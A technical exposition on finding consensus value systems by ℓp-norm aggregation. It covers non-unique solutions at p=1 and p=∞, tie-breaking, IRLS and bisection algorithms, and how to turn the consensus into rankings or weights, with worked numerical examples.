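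The regression form becomes useful when we can't choose each entry of the consensus separately. This happens if we add constraints, such as requiring the consensus to be a proper ranking, or if we want to limit each person's total disagreement rather than their largest single residual, since the total depends on all of their entries. The median and the midrange then no longer give the answer in general, but the linear programs need only a few more lines to cover these cases.

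### When the answer is not unique

For any p strictly between 1 and ∞ there is exactly one best consensus. If we picture b as a point in space and the possible values of Ax as a flat surface, the consensus corresponds to the point on the surface nearest to b. The textbook chapter *Geometric problems* explains that a closed convex set, such as this surface, has exactly one nearest point if the norm is strictly convex, as it is for these values of p. Strict convexity roughly means that the set of points at a fixed distance from b is curved everywhere, as a sphere is. At p = 1 and p = ∞ that set has flat faces, and a flat face can touch the surface along a whole stretch of points that are all equally near to b.

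Four stakeholders with equal influence and two entries are enough to show both kinds of tie:

| Stakeholder | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 |
| Spread | 1.6 | 0.6 |

At p = 1, any x from 0 to 0.4 is a best answer for entry 1. Two stakeholders' values are at or below x and two are at or above it, so moving x within this interval reduces the residuals on one side by exactly as much as it increases them on the other, and their sum stays at 2. Entry 2 has only one best answer, 0.9, because the two middle stakeholders both have that value.

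The median is not unique when the number of equally influential stakeholders is even and the middle two values differ. With unequal influence, this happens only if the stakeholders below some point have exactly half of the total influence, which is very unlikely when a country's influence is its population. The Dutch consultation had an odd number of participants, so its medians are unique. But the European data cover 34 countries, so medians can be non-unique when the countries have equal influence, and this affects the published results.

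At p = ∞, entry 1 has the widest spread. Its consensus must be −0.2, where A and D both have a residual of 0.8. This is the smallest possible maximum, and nothing we do with entry 2 can reduce it. Entry 2 only has to avoid making things worse, so it can be anything within 0.8 of all four stakeholders. In general, if R is half of the widest spread, an entry can lie anywhere in the band

from (largest number − R) to (smallest number + R)

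Entry 2 can take any value from 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Only entries with the widest spread have a single possible value.

The upper end of the band, 1.2, is not a possible judgement because the scale ends at 1. Medians, means and midranges always lie between the smallest and largest numbers the stakeholders gave, so they stay on the scale. The linear program at p = ∞ can give values outside it unless we add the scale's limits as constraints.

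The answer we get depends on the solver. The simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programs, moves between corners of the set of permitted points and stops at a best corner. Here it would return 0 or 0.4 for entry 1 at p = 1, and 0.2 or 1.2 for entry 2 at p = ∞. Interior-point methods, which approach the solution through the middle of the set, tend to stop somewhere inside the interval or band. Two people using different solvers on the same data can therefore publish different consensus value systems that are both correct.

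### Choosing among equally good answers

A rule for breaking ties between solutions makes the result reproducible. One rule is to take the limit of the solutions as p approaches 1 or ∞, since the solution is unique for every p strictly between them.

Near p = 1, we can approximate each term of the sum:

|r|^p ≈ |r| + (p − 1) |r| ln |r|

All the medians have the same sum of |r|, so the second part decides between them. Setting its derivative to zero gives a simple condition when influence is equal and there is an interval of medians. The product of the distances to the stakeholders below x must equal the product of the distances to those above it. For entry 1 this means

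(x + 1)(x − 0) = (0.4 − x)(0.6 − x)

which gives x = 0.12. As a check, the solution is about 0.112 at p = 1.1 and 0.119 at p = 1.01. The limit lies below the middle of the interval, 0.2, because stakeholder A is so far down. The idea is old. Jackson (1921), in *Note on the median of a set of numbers*, used the limit to single out one median. Jackson (1923) extended the approach to quartiles and other percentiles by giving the residuals on the two sides different factors, and conceded that this was of theoretical rather than practical interest.

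For every finite p we solve each entry separately, and as p→∞ each solution approaches the midrange of its entry. The limit is therefore the midrange everywhere, which in the example is (−0.2, 0.7). *Convergence of L_p approximations as p→∞* proves a more general result for this kind of problem, that the limit is the only approximation that is best at p = ∞ both overall and on every part of the data taken separately. For value systems, the parts are groups of entries. The answer 0.2 for entry 2 is part of a best consensus overall, but the best answer for entry 2 alone is 0.7.

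Another rule, called strict approximation, is to minimise the residuals in order of size. We first make the largest residual as small as possible. Among the solutions that achieve this, we make the next-largest as small as possible, and so on until only one solution remains. The rule originates in *Tchebycheff approximation in a compact metric space* (Rice, 1962). It resembles the leximin principle in economics, which gives priority to the worst-off person, then the second worst-off, and so on. For U_∞, however, the order is over single residuals, so the same person can appear in it several times.

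In the example, the two largest residuals are both 0.8 and both on entry 1, which fixes entry 1 at −0.2. The largest residual on entry 2 is smallest when that entry is 0.7. This strict solution is also the limit of the ℓp solutions as p grows, and the two agree for any data when the entries are separate problems. If the entries depend on each other, we can find the strict solution by solving a series of linear programs, fixing at each step the residuals that can't get any smaller. Thiran and Thiry (1987), in *Strict Chebyshev approximation for general systems of linear equations*, treat the regression with an arbitrary A. If we also restrict which answers are permitted, the solutions for growing p do not always approach the strict one.

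The two rules already differ at p = 1. Choosing the median of entry 1 that minimises the largest residual gives 0, the point closest to stakeholder A. The limit gives 0.12, and the usual convention of averaging the two middle numbers gives 0.2. Even differences this small can reverse a preference if the interval of medians contains the point of indifference.

At p = ∞ the midrange has more support, since it is also the centre of the band. A reasonable alternative is to keep the largest residual at its minimum of 0.8 and then choose the consensus with the smallest total disagreement. Entry 2 would then be 0.9, its median, because the median lies inside the band. Salas-Molina and colleagues did something similar when they combined p = 1 with p = ∞ for the Swedish forest interviews.

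| Entry 2 | Total disagreement | Residual of stakeholder A | Largest residual over both entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both consensuses are optimal at p = ∞, so choosing that exponent doesn't determine which is better. Someone who chose it because large disagreements matter most has a reason to apply the same concern to every entry and prefer 0.7. But 0.9 is closer to three of the four stakeholders, and someone who only wanted to limit the worst disagreement could accept it.

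## Solving the problem for values of p in between

The median, the mean and the midrange give the consensus at p = 1, 2 and ∞, but none of them gives it at p = 3 or p = 1.5. For such values, we can take the linear program for p = 1 and replace each s_ik in its sum with s_ik^p. The constraints stay linear, but the function to minimise is now curved, so software for linear programs can't solve it. The new program is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

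### One answer, but usually no formula

For a single entry, the function to minimise is

F(x) = Σ w_i |x − t_i|^p

For p greater than 1, each stakeholder's term is strictly convex. Their sum is therefore strictly convex too, so the consensus is unique.

The balance condition for median, mean and midrange shows where the lowest point is. Subtracting its right side from its left gives a function G:

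G(x) = Σ w_i (x − t_i)^(p−1) over stakeholders below x − Σ w_i (t_i − x)^(p−1) over stakeholders above x

As x rises, the first sum grows and the second shrinks, so G always increases. If the stakeholders disagree, G is negative at the smallest number anyone gave and positive at the largest. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, at the consensus value.

Finding that point is harder than knowing that it exists. If p is a whole number, G is made of pieces of polynomials of degree p − 1. At p = 2 the polynomial is a straight line, which is why the answer is simply the mean. At p = 4 it is a cubic. For three equally influential stakeholders who judge an option at 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, the equation is

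3x³ − 3x² + 3.48x − 0.664 = 0

and its solution is about 0.22, between the mean of 0.33 and the midrange of 0.2. Cubic equations have a formula, though an unwieldy one. From p = 6 upwards the degree is at least five, and no general formula built from roots exists. At p = 2.5 the equation isn't a polynomial at all.

### Two camps

If the stakeholders hold only two different opinions, there is a simple formula for every p. Suppose that one camp, with total influence W_a, gives the number a, and the other, with total influence W_b, gives the larger number b. The consensus lies between them, so the balance condition has one term on each side:

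W_a (x − a)^(p−1) = W_b (b − x)^(p−1)

We divide by W_a and take the (p − 1)-th root:

x − a = r (b − x), where r = (W_b / W_a)^(1/(p−1))

Solving for x gives the consensus:

x = (a + r b) / (1 + r)

The number r is the first camp's distance from the consensus divided by the second camp's. The table applies the formula to a camp at 0 with 90% of the influence and a camp at 1 with 10%.

| p | r | Consensus |
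|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.803 | 0.45 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.50 |

At p = 2, r is the ratio of the influences, 1/9. At p = 3, r is the square root of that ratio, and at p = 5 it is the fourth root. At p = 1.5, r is the square of the ratio, 1/81, so the smaller camp has almost no effect.

The formula also shows another reason linear programming can't work here. At p = 4 the consensus is 1/(1 + ∛9), about 0.325, which is irrational. The corners of a linear program are solutions of linear equations, so they are rational whenever its data are. Adil, Kyng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fast Algorithms for ℓp-Regression* that, in general, the exact solution may be irrational unless p is 1, 2 or ∞. For any other p, software can only approximate the answer, though as closely as we like.

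We can also run the formula backwards and ask which p produces a given compromise:

p = 1 + ln(W_a / W_b) / ln((b − x) / (x − a))

It gives the exponents mentioned earlier, 3 and about 1.37, at which a nine-to-one and a six-to-four split reach 0.25.

Real data can take this two-camp form. In the Dutch energy consultation every judgement is 0 or 1, so the formula gives all 30 entries of the consensus judgements at any p. Lera-Leri and colleagues published the share of participants who judged each entry 1. The smallest share is 0.4%, or three people out of 795, who counted leadership as relevant to becoming a major energy supplier. For that share, the formula gives a consensus entry of 0.004 at p = 2, about 0.06 at p = 3 and about 0.2 at p = 5.

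### Iteratively reweighted least squares

With three or more different opinions, we generally need a method that approaches the answer in steps. Iteratively reweighted least squares, or IRLS, is a family of such methods that goes back to 1961. It turns the problem for any p into a series of problems for p = 2, by splitting each stakeholder's term into two factors:

w_i |x − t_i|^p = [ w_i |x − t_i|^(p−2) ] · (x − t_i)²

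If the factor in square brackets were a fixed number, this would be ordinary least squares and the answer would be a weighted mean. In fact it depends on x, which we don't know yet, so we guess x and then correct the guess:

1. Start from some x, usually the mean.
2. Calculate a multiplier for each stakeholder, m_i = w_i |x − t_i|^(p−2).
3. Replace x with the mean that these multipliers give, Σ m_i t_i / Σ m_i.
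4. Go back to step 2 with the new x, and stop when x no longer changes.

If x stops changing, then Σ m_i (x − t_i) = 0, which is the same equation as G(x) = 0, so x is the right answer. However, the procedure may not converge.

In the 90/10 example at p = 5, the right answer is 0.366. If we start from the mean, 0.1, the large camp's multiplier is 90 × 0.1³ = 0.09 and the small camp's is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the new x is 7.29 / 7.38, or about 0.99. Now the large camp is the distant one, so its multiplier is far larger and x falls almost to 0. The next step takes x back to about 1, and it keeps alternating like this for ever.

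| Step | Plain IRLS | Moving a quarter of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.366 |

The last column works because the plain method moves in the right direction but too far. Step 3 changes x by −G(x)/M, where M is the sum of the multipliers. The slope of G is (p − 1)M, so close to the answer x* we have

G(x) ≈ (p − 1) M (x − x*)

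The change is therefore about −(p − 1)(x − x*), which is p − 1 times what it should be. This holds for any number of stakeholders. After each step, the error is about 2 − p times the previous one:

- At p = 2.5 the error changes sign and halves, so the method converges.
- At p = 3 it changes sign and keeps its size. In the 90/10 example, x alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 and never reaches the answer, 0.25.
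- At p = 5 it changes sign and triples.

This agrees with the findings of Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019), who report in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression* that the plain version is reliable in practice for p between 1.5 and 3 and often diverges when p is 3.5 or more. They also cite a 1985 proof by Osborne that the plain version converges for 1 ≤ p < 3 if it starts close enough to the solution.

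One fix is to move only 1/(p − 1) of each step, or a quarter when p = 5. This turns the procedure into Newton's method for solving G(x) = 0, and it reaches 0.366 in three steps. Engineers who design digital filters have used similar fixes for decades. *Iterative Design of L_p Digital Filters* (Vargas and Burrus, 2012) lists several, including Karlovitz's method, which takes a constant fraction of each step, and Kahng's rule for choosing that fraction. Another approach is to solve the problem at p = 2 and raise p gradually, starting each time from the previous solution. According to Adil and colleagues, these changes help in practice, but nobody had proved that they always work.

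Below p = 2, multiplying the steps by 1/(p − 1) lengthens them instead of shortening them. At p = 1.5 it doubles them, and the first step from 0.1 lands at −0.03, outside the range of the opinions. The plain version works better there, going from 0.1 to 0.036, 0.021 and 0.016 on its way to the answer, 0.012. But if x ever equals a stakeholder's number exactly, the residual is 0 and the multiplier, 0 raised to a negative power, is infinite.

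### The algorithm with a guarantee

For exponents other than 1, 2 and ∞, Lera-Leri and colleagues use the algorithm from the 2019 paper, called p-IRLS, and its published code. It starts from the least-squares solution, and each round works as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a number, i, that limits how far the current solution can still be from the best one. More precisely, the excess of F over its minimum is at most 16p times i.
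2. It calculates the multipliers |Ax − b|^(p−2), as plain IRLS does, and adds the same small amount to each.
3. It solves a least-squares problem with these multipliers, but uses the result only as a direction in which to move.
4. It searches along that direction for the point where F is smallest, and moves there.
5. If the round has made too little progress, it halves i. It stops when i is small enough compared with F.

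In the 90/10 example, x jumped wildly because the large camp was close to it, so that camp's multiplier was tiny and had almost no effect on where x went next. The small constant added in step 2 prevents any multiplier from vanishing. The search in step 4 ensures that F never gets worse from one round to the next.

If x has only one entry, the first search in step 4 solves the entire problem, because x can only move up or down and the search finds the best point on that line. The rest of the algorithm is useful when many unknowns have to change together, as they do in most regressions.

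The guarantee is that, for any p of 2 or more and any tolerance ε, the algorithm returns a solution whose F is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The number of rounds is at most a constant times

p^3.5 · m^((p−2)/(2(p−1))) · log(m/ε)

where m is the number of rows of A. The exponent of m is 0 at p = 2 and approaches 1/2 as p grows. With the 272 rows of the European judgement problem, the middle factor is about 4 at p = 3 and about 8 at p = 5, and it never exceeds 16.5. Since ε appears only inside a logarithm, high accuracy costs little extra.

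In practice the algorithm needs far fewer rounds than this bound, whose first factor alone is almost 900,000 at p = 50. In experiments by Adil and colleagues with random matrices of 1,000 rows and 850 columns, the algorithm took 60 to 80 rounds and at most 2.5 seconds. The number of rounds hardly depended on the size of the problem.

The guarantee applies to F, but finding which value comes first requires accurate entries in the consensus. The 2019 paper also bounds the error in the entries, although that bound shrinks only with the p-th root of the error in F. At p = 10, an error in F of one part in 100 million contributes a factor of 0.16 to the bound, which is not reassuring on its own. However, the bound is very cautious for consensus problems. In the 90/10 example at p = 10, the same error in F corresponds to an error of about 0.000007 in the consensus.

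### Does it converge for every p?

In both 2022 and 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues called IRLS the only approach to ℓp regression guaranteed to converge for any p. The 2019 paper does not support this, because its theorem covers only p ≥ 2 and it presents p-IRLS as the first IRLS algorithm with such a guarantee, rather than the only ℓp regression method with one.

Adil and colleagues' 2022 paper describes two earlier methods that also have guarantees. The interior-point framework that Nesterov and Nemirovskii published in 1994 works for every p from 1 to ∞, inclusive. A 2018 method by Bubeck and others works for every p strictly between 1 and ∞. p-IRLS is faster and simpler than both. In the 2019 experiments, it was 10 to 50 times faster than CVX, a standard package that uses interior-point methods.

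How much this matters depends on the paper. The 2024 article defines p as a whole number and treats 1, 2 and ∞ separately, so p-IRLS is needed only for p ≥ 3, where the theorem always applies. The 2022 paper allows any real number from 1 upwards, and its charts include values between 1 and 2, where the theorem doesn't apply. The plotted results for those values may still be correct. The problem still has exactly one solution for each of them, and a result is easy to check by seeing whether G is 0 there.

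Later work has closed the gap. Ene, Nguyen and Vladu (2025), in *Improved ℓp Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares*, give an IRLS algorithm for every p strictly between 1 and ∞. For p below 2 they use duality, a standard technique that replaces a minimisation with a companion problem whose solution can be converted back. The companion has the exponent q for which

1/p + 1/q = 1

The companion exponent is 3 for p = 1.5 and 11 for p = 1.1, so an algorithm that works for exponents above 2 is enough. On six real datasets at p = 8, their algorithm needed 36 to 42 rounds, while p-IRLS needed 44 to 50. On average, it was 1 to 2.6 times as fast as p-IRLS.

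### Halving an interval

For the consensus problem as Lera-Leri and colleagues pose it, none of these algorithms is necessary. Each entry is a separate problem with one unknown, and G increases from a negative to a positive value. We can therefore find the consensus by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. We start with the interval between the smallest and the largest number anyone gave and calculate G at its middle. If G is positive there, the consensus is in the lower half, and if G is negative, it is in the upper half. The first four steps for the 90/10 example at p = 5 are:

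| x | Influence below, 90x⁴ | Influence above, 10(1 − x)⁴ | The consensus is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.63 | 0.63 | below 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 3.16 | above 0.25 |
| 0.375 | 1.78 | 1.53 | below 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.86 | 2.23 | above 0.3125 |

Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width, and 20 to about a millionth. Bisection can't diverge, it works for every finite p above 1, and its accuracy is measured on the entry itself, not on F. The only precaution needed is at very large p, where the powers can become too large or too small for a computer to store. Dividing all the residuals by the largest one solves this without changing the sign of G.

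With 50 halvings, finding the five numbers that determine the European consensus means calculating 8,500 powers (5 entries × 34 countries × 50). The Dutch consultation, with 30 judgements and 5 ranks for each of 795 participants, requires about 1.4 million. A laptop can do either calculation in a fraction of a second.

Solving for each entry separately by bisection no longer works once a constraint links the entries. The problem that Adil and colleagues solve allows equality constraints, so p-IRLS could find the closest value weights that sum to 1. Their formulation doesn't allow inequality constraints, such as the limits of a scale or a rule that two values must be at least one rank apart. Problems with these constraints are still convex, so a general package such as CVX can solve them, and although it is slow, that hardly matters with so few unknowns.

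The 2022 and 2024 papers were the first to calculate and examine the intermediate consensuses for value systems, but doing so did not depend on a recent advance in algorithms. The equation G(x) = 0 was just as easy to solve before these papers, and p = 2 needs only an average. Lera-Leri and colleagues state in 2024 that computing the consensus for any single p was not possible before with this distance, because González-Pachón and Romero could deal only with p = 1 and p = ∞. That is a fair description of the earlier models, which rely on linear programming.

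## Getting a ranking or value weights out of the consensus

The minimisation computes each number in the consensus independently, but preferences in a ranking should not run in a circle, and value weights must add up to 1. Lera-Leri and colleagues add no constraints to enforce this in either of their papers. Whether the result is still usable depends on how the stakeholders wrote down their preferences.

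### Sorting fractional ranks

Ranks are the easiest case. The consensus positions are usually fractions, and a position of 2.5 means that the value lies between second and third place. Lera-Leri and colleagues sort the values by position and treat two values as tied when their positions differ by 0.05 or less. The positions can't form a cycle because numbers can always be sorted.

The tie rule can still produce odd results. If three values have positions 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first is ahead of the third. The tolerance is also fixed, while the positions move closer together as p grows. Suppose 90% of stakeholders rank a value first and 10% rank it fifth, and everyone ranks another value third. The first value is ahead at every finite p, but from about p = 45 the gap is below 0.05 and the two values count as tied.

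At p = 2 a value's position is its average rank. Sorting by average rank gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which voters give each candidate points according to its place. This order is also the strict ranking (one without ties) that is closest to the stakeholders at p = 2. If n equally influential stakeholders give a value the average rank m, then placing it at position r costs

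Σ_i (R_i − r)² = n (m − r)² + a constant

so the closest strict ranking to the stakeholders is also the closest to their averages, which is the sorted order. *On the Borda-Kendall Consensus Method for Priority Ranking Problems* (1982) reports this equivalence for rankings without ties, and finds that the Borda method does not perform as claimed when there are ties.

One reason is that there are several ways to number a ranking with ties. Suppose one stakeholder ranks a, b, c in that order, and another ties b and c above a.

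| Numbering after a tie | Second stakeholder's ranks for a, b, c | Average ranks | Consensus at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next value takes the next number | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | a and b tie, then c |
| Next value skips a number | 3, 1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 2 | b, then a and c tie |
| Tied values take the average place | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.75, 2.25 | b, a, c |

The three conventions give three different rankings. Lera-Leri and colleagues give tied values the same position but do not specify the position of the next value. They can't have given tied values the average of their positions, because the five average ranks would then add up to 15, but the ones they published add up to 13.38.

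A more principled way to decide when the consensus should contain a tie is to look for the closest ranking among all rankings, including those with ties. If tied values take the average place, two values competing for neighbouring places tie at p = 2 whenever their average ranks differ by less than 0.5, which is ten times the tolerance of 0.05.

### The closest strict ranking

For exponents other than 2, sorting the positions doesn't always give the closest strict ranking. In this example three stakeholders all rank a second:

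| Stakeholder | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The medians have a total disagreement of 9 with the stakeholders. Sorting the values by median puts *a* first, and any strict ranking that starts with *a* has a total of 14. Leaving *a* in second place, where everyone put it, reduces the total to 12, whichever of the other values comes first.

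We can find the closest strict ranking by adding the constraint that each value takes exactly one place and each place goes to exactly one value. This turns the task into an assignment problem, like giving workers different jobs at the lowest total cost. The cost of putting value j in place r is

c(j, r) = Σ_i w_i |R_i[j] − r|^p

Cook and Seiford (1978), in *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation*, found the closest complete ranking in this way. The same formulation works for any finite p, because p affects only the costs.

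A variable that records whether value j takes place r can only be 0 or 1, and problems with such integer variables are often much harder than linear programs. The assignment problem is an exception, because even when the variables are allowed to be fractions, every corner of the resulting linear program consists of whole numbers. *Ordinal Ranking and Intensity of Preference* (1986) proves that a related ranking problem, in which voters also state how strongly they prefer one option to another, has the same property. The program is also small, with 25 variables and 10 constraints for five values, however many stakeholders there are.

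Allowing ties in the consensus makes the problem harder because the number of places is no longer fixed. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation: The Case of Ties* (1982) uses branch and bound, a search that divides the possible answers into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best one.

The closest strict ranking is not necessarily a better summary than the sorted one. In the example, a beats each of b, c and d by two stakeholders to one, so most people would probably accept it as the group's first choice. The constrained problem instead puts b, c or d first and a second. All six such rankings have the same total, so the solver's choice among them is arbitrary.

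### Cycles in pairwise preferences

Pairwise matrices can fail more seriously. Suppose three equally influential stakeholders have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The table shows their pairwise preferences (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the consensus.

| | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
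| Consensus, p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consensus, p = 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Consensus, p = 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Consensus, p = 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Consensus, p = ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The consensus prefers a to b, b to c and c to a at every finite p, although no stakeholder has circular preferences. This is Condorcet's paradox. At p = ∞ the cycle disappears, but only because the consensus is indifferent among all three values. If the same stakeholders' preferences were expressed as ranks, the three values would tie at every p, since each has one first, one second and one third place.

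The matrix example in both papers by Lera-Leri and colleagues compares only two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A cycle needs at least three, so the problem can't arise there, though it could with a longer list of values.

Raising p doesn't remove the cycle because all the entries are 0 or 1. For any finite p, the two-camp formula then gives a consensus above 0.5 whenever the camp at 1 has more influence. So the exponent changes how strong each preference is but not its direction. Choosing p = 5 to protect minorities would give the same order of values as choosing p = 1. The exponent can change the direction only if stakeholders give graded preferences, such as 0.75.

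With ranks, by contrast, p can change the order of the same people's values. Suppose that three stakeholders rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a:

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus ranks of a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 | 1.8, 1.6, 2.6 | 2, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Order from the ranks | a, b, c | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| Order from the pairwise matrix | a, b, c | a, b, c | indifference between a and b and between a and c |

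The order from the ranks changes at p ≈ 1.6 because two stakeholders put a last, and their large residuals count for more as p rises. The pairwise matrix records only that they prefer b to a, not that they put a two places below b. At p = 2 the two notations therefore give different values as the group's most important, and neither result is a mistake.

The matrix at p = ∞ is not a ranking either. Everyone prefers b to c, so the midrange for that pair is 1, but a ties with both. In a ranking, two values that each tie with a would also tie with each other.

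### Removing the cycles

The simplest repair, which needs no constraints, is to add up each value's row in the consensus matrix and sort the values by these totals. At p = 2, with strict preferences, this gives the Borda order again. The drawback is that a value can come first even though a majority prefers another one to it. In the last example the rows add up to 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c, so b comes first although a majority prefers a to b. In the three-stakeholder cycle all the totals are equal, so the values tie.

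Another repair is to give each value j a score s_j and require

P_S(j, k) = 0.5 + s_j − s_k

for every pair. A value with a higher score is then always preferred to one with a lower score, so there can be no cycle. The constraints are linear, so the problem remains a linear or convex program, but they link the entries, so we can no longer solve for each one separately.

For the three-stakeholder cycle, this version gives indifference at every p above 1. At p = 1 it has no unique solution, because every permitted set of scores has the same total disagreement.

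Requiring the consensus matrix to come from scores can also weaken preferences that everyone shares. Suppose everyone strictly ranks a above b and b above c, and writes 1 for a over b, b over c and a over c. No scores can reproduce this matrix, because the preference for a over c, measured from 0.5, would have to be the sum of the other two. At p = 2, with entries limited to the range from 0 to 1, the closest matrix that scores can produce has 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The order is right, but the preferences for a over b and b over c are weaker.

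To get a strict ranking without weakening any preference, we can require every entry of the consensus to be 0 or 1 and rule out cycles directly. For any three values a, b and c, the entries for a over b, b over c and c over a must add up to 1 or 2, because a sum of 0 or 3 would be a cycle. This repair needs integer variables because the linear constraints alone still allow cycles. For example, three entries of 2/3 add up to 2, which satisfies the constraints, but they still form a cycle.

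If the stakeholders' own entries are also 0 or 1, the residuals can only be 0 or 1, and raising them to a power changes nothing. The closest strict ranking is then the one the Kemeny rule picks, for every finite p. In the three-stakeholder example, the stakeholders' own rankings tie for closest. Each has 4 disagreements in total, compared with 3 for the cycle.

No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, but value systems are usually small enough for a computer to check every ranking. Five values have only 120 strict rankings, or 541 if we allow ties. Twenty values have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ strict rankings, so we would need an integer programming solver.

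### Value weights that don't add up to 1

If stakeholders state their preferences as value weights, the consensus entries may not add up to 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stakeholder B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Stakeholder C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Consensus, p = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Consensus, p = 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
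| Consensus, p = 3 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 1.04 |
| Consensus, p = ∞ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

With more than two values, only p = 2 guarantees that the consensus weights sum to 1, because it averages each weight and averaging preserves the sum. With two values, they sum to 1 for any p between 1 and ∞, because the second weight is always 1 minus the first.

We can fix this by requiring the consensus weights to sum to 1 and solving again. In the example, the total disagreement at p = 1 rises from 1.5 to 1.6, and any three weights of at least 0.3 that sum to 1 are now equally good solutions, including (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and equal thirds. Which value came first would depend on which solution the solver returned. For every p > 1, including p = ∞, the only solution is equal thirds. At p = ∞, the largest residual rises from 0.25 to about 0.267.

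A repair that takes less computation is to divide each weight by the sum. In this example it gives equal thirds for every p, but in general the two repairs differ. Suppose there are four values, and all three stakeholders give value 1 a weight of 0.25. They give the other three values the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 in rotation, so that each of them gets each weight once.

| | Value 1 | Values 2, 3 and 4 | Sum |
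|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, no constraint | 0.25 | 0.2 each | 0.85 |
| p = 1, divided by the sum | 0.294 | 0.235 each | 1 |
| p = 1, solved with the constraint | 0.25 | at least 0.2 each, 0.75 in total | 1 |
| p = ∞, no constraint | 0.25 | 0.275 each | 1.075 |
| p = ∞, divided by the sum | 0.233 | 0.256 each | 1 |
| p = ∞, solved with the constraint | 0.175 | 0.275 each | 1 |

Dividing by the sum changes the weight of value 1, even though all three stakeholders agreed on it. Solving with the constraint at p = 1 leaves that weight unchanged, because moving it would increase its distance from all three stakeholders at once. At p = ∞, the constraint changes only the weight of value 1. The other weights must stay at 0.275 to keep the largest residual at 0.225, but the weight of value 1 can move by 0.075 without affecting that maximum.

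The correction can make a weight negative. If everyone gives value 1 a weight of 0.05 and the other three values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 in rotation, the solution at p = ∞ gives value 1 a weight of −0.125. We must therefore also require every weight to be at least 0, as Flachs and De Smet do for their decision makers' weights. With this constraint, value 1 gets a weight of 0 and the others get a third each.

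Computing the constrained weights is still easy. Linear programs still handle p = 1 and p = ∞, and for other exponents we can adapt the bisection from the previous section. Instead of each being 0, the functions G_j for the individual values must now all equal the same number μ:

G_j(x_j) = μ for every value j

Raising μ raises every x_j, so we can find the right μ by a second bisection, stopping when the weights add up to 1. A weight that would fall below 0 stays at 0. The calculation takes perhaps 50 times as long as before, but still only seconds for a handful of values.

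### From pairwise comparisons to weights

Stakeholders may also compare values in pairs when we want a set of weights. González-Pachón and Romero (2007), in *Inferring consensus weights from pairwise comparison matrices without suitable properties*, address this problem for a different kind of matrix. Its entry m_jk estimates how many times as important object j is as object k, on Saaty's scale from 1/9 to 9. If someone's comparisons were perfectly consistent, the weights v would satisfy v_j / v_k = m_jk for every pair.

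Real comparisons rarely do. In their first example, someone rates object 1 as 5 times as important as object 2, but object 2 as a quarter as important as object 1, when it should be a fifth. Dopazo and González-Pachón (2003), in *Consistency-Driven Approximation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, had already used distance minimisation to get weights from such matrices. González-Pachón and Romero minimise

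[ Σ_j Σ_k |m_jk v_k − v_j|^p ]^(1/p), subject to Σ_j v_j = 1 and v_j > 0

The constraint on the sum is necessary here because without it we could make every difference as small as we liked by shrinking all the weights towards 0. The exponent affects the result even for this one person. Object 4 comes first at p = 1, with a weight of 0.48, but object 3 narrowly comes first at p = ∞.

González-Pachón and Romero distinguish three ways to get a group's weights. We can find each person's weights and combine them, as Linares and Romero did in their electricity study. We can combine the matrices into a consensus matrix and derive weights from it, which suits a group that wants to act as a unit. Or we can derive the weights directly from everyone's matrices in one minimisation, which suits people who want to remain separate individuals. They tried the last two methods on four decision makers comparing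 four objects. In the table, "sum" means minimising total disagreement. "Maximum" means minimising the largest single difference when the weights come from the consensus matrix, and the largest total disagreement for any one person when they come directly from several people's matrices.

| Route | Weights of objects 1 to 4 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix by sum, weights by sum | 0.492, 0.233, 0.111, 0.164 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
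| Matrix by sum, weights by maximum | 0.414, 0.239, 0.229, 0.118 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Matrix by maximum, weights by sum | 0.472, 0.157, 0.214, 0.157 | 1, 3, then 2 and 4 tie |
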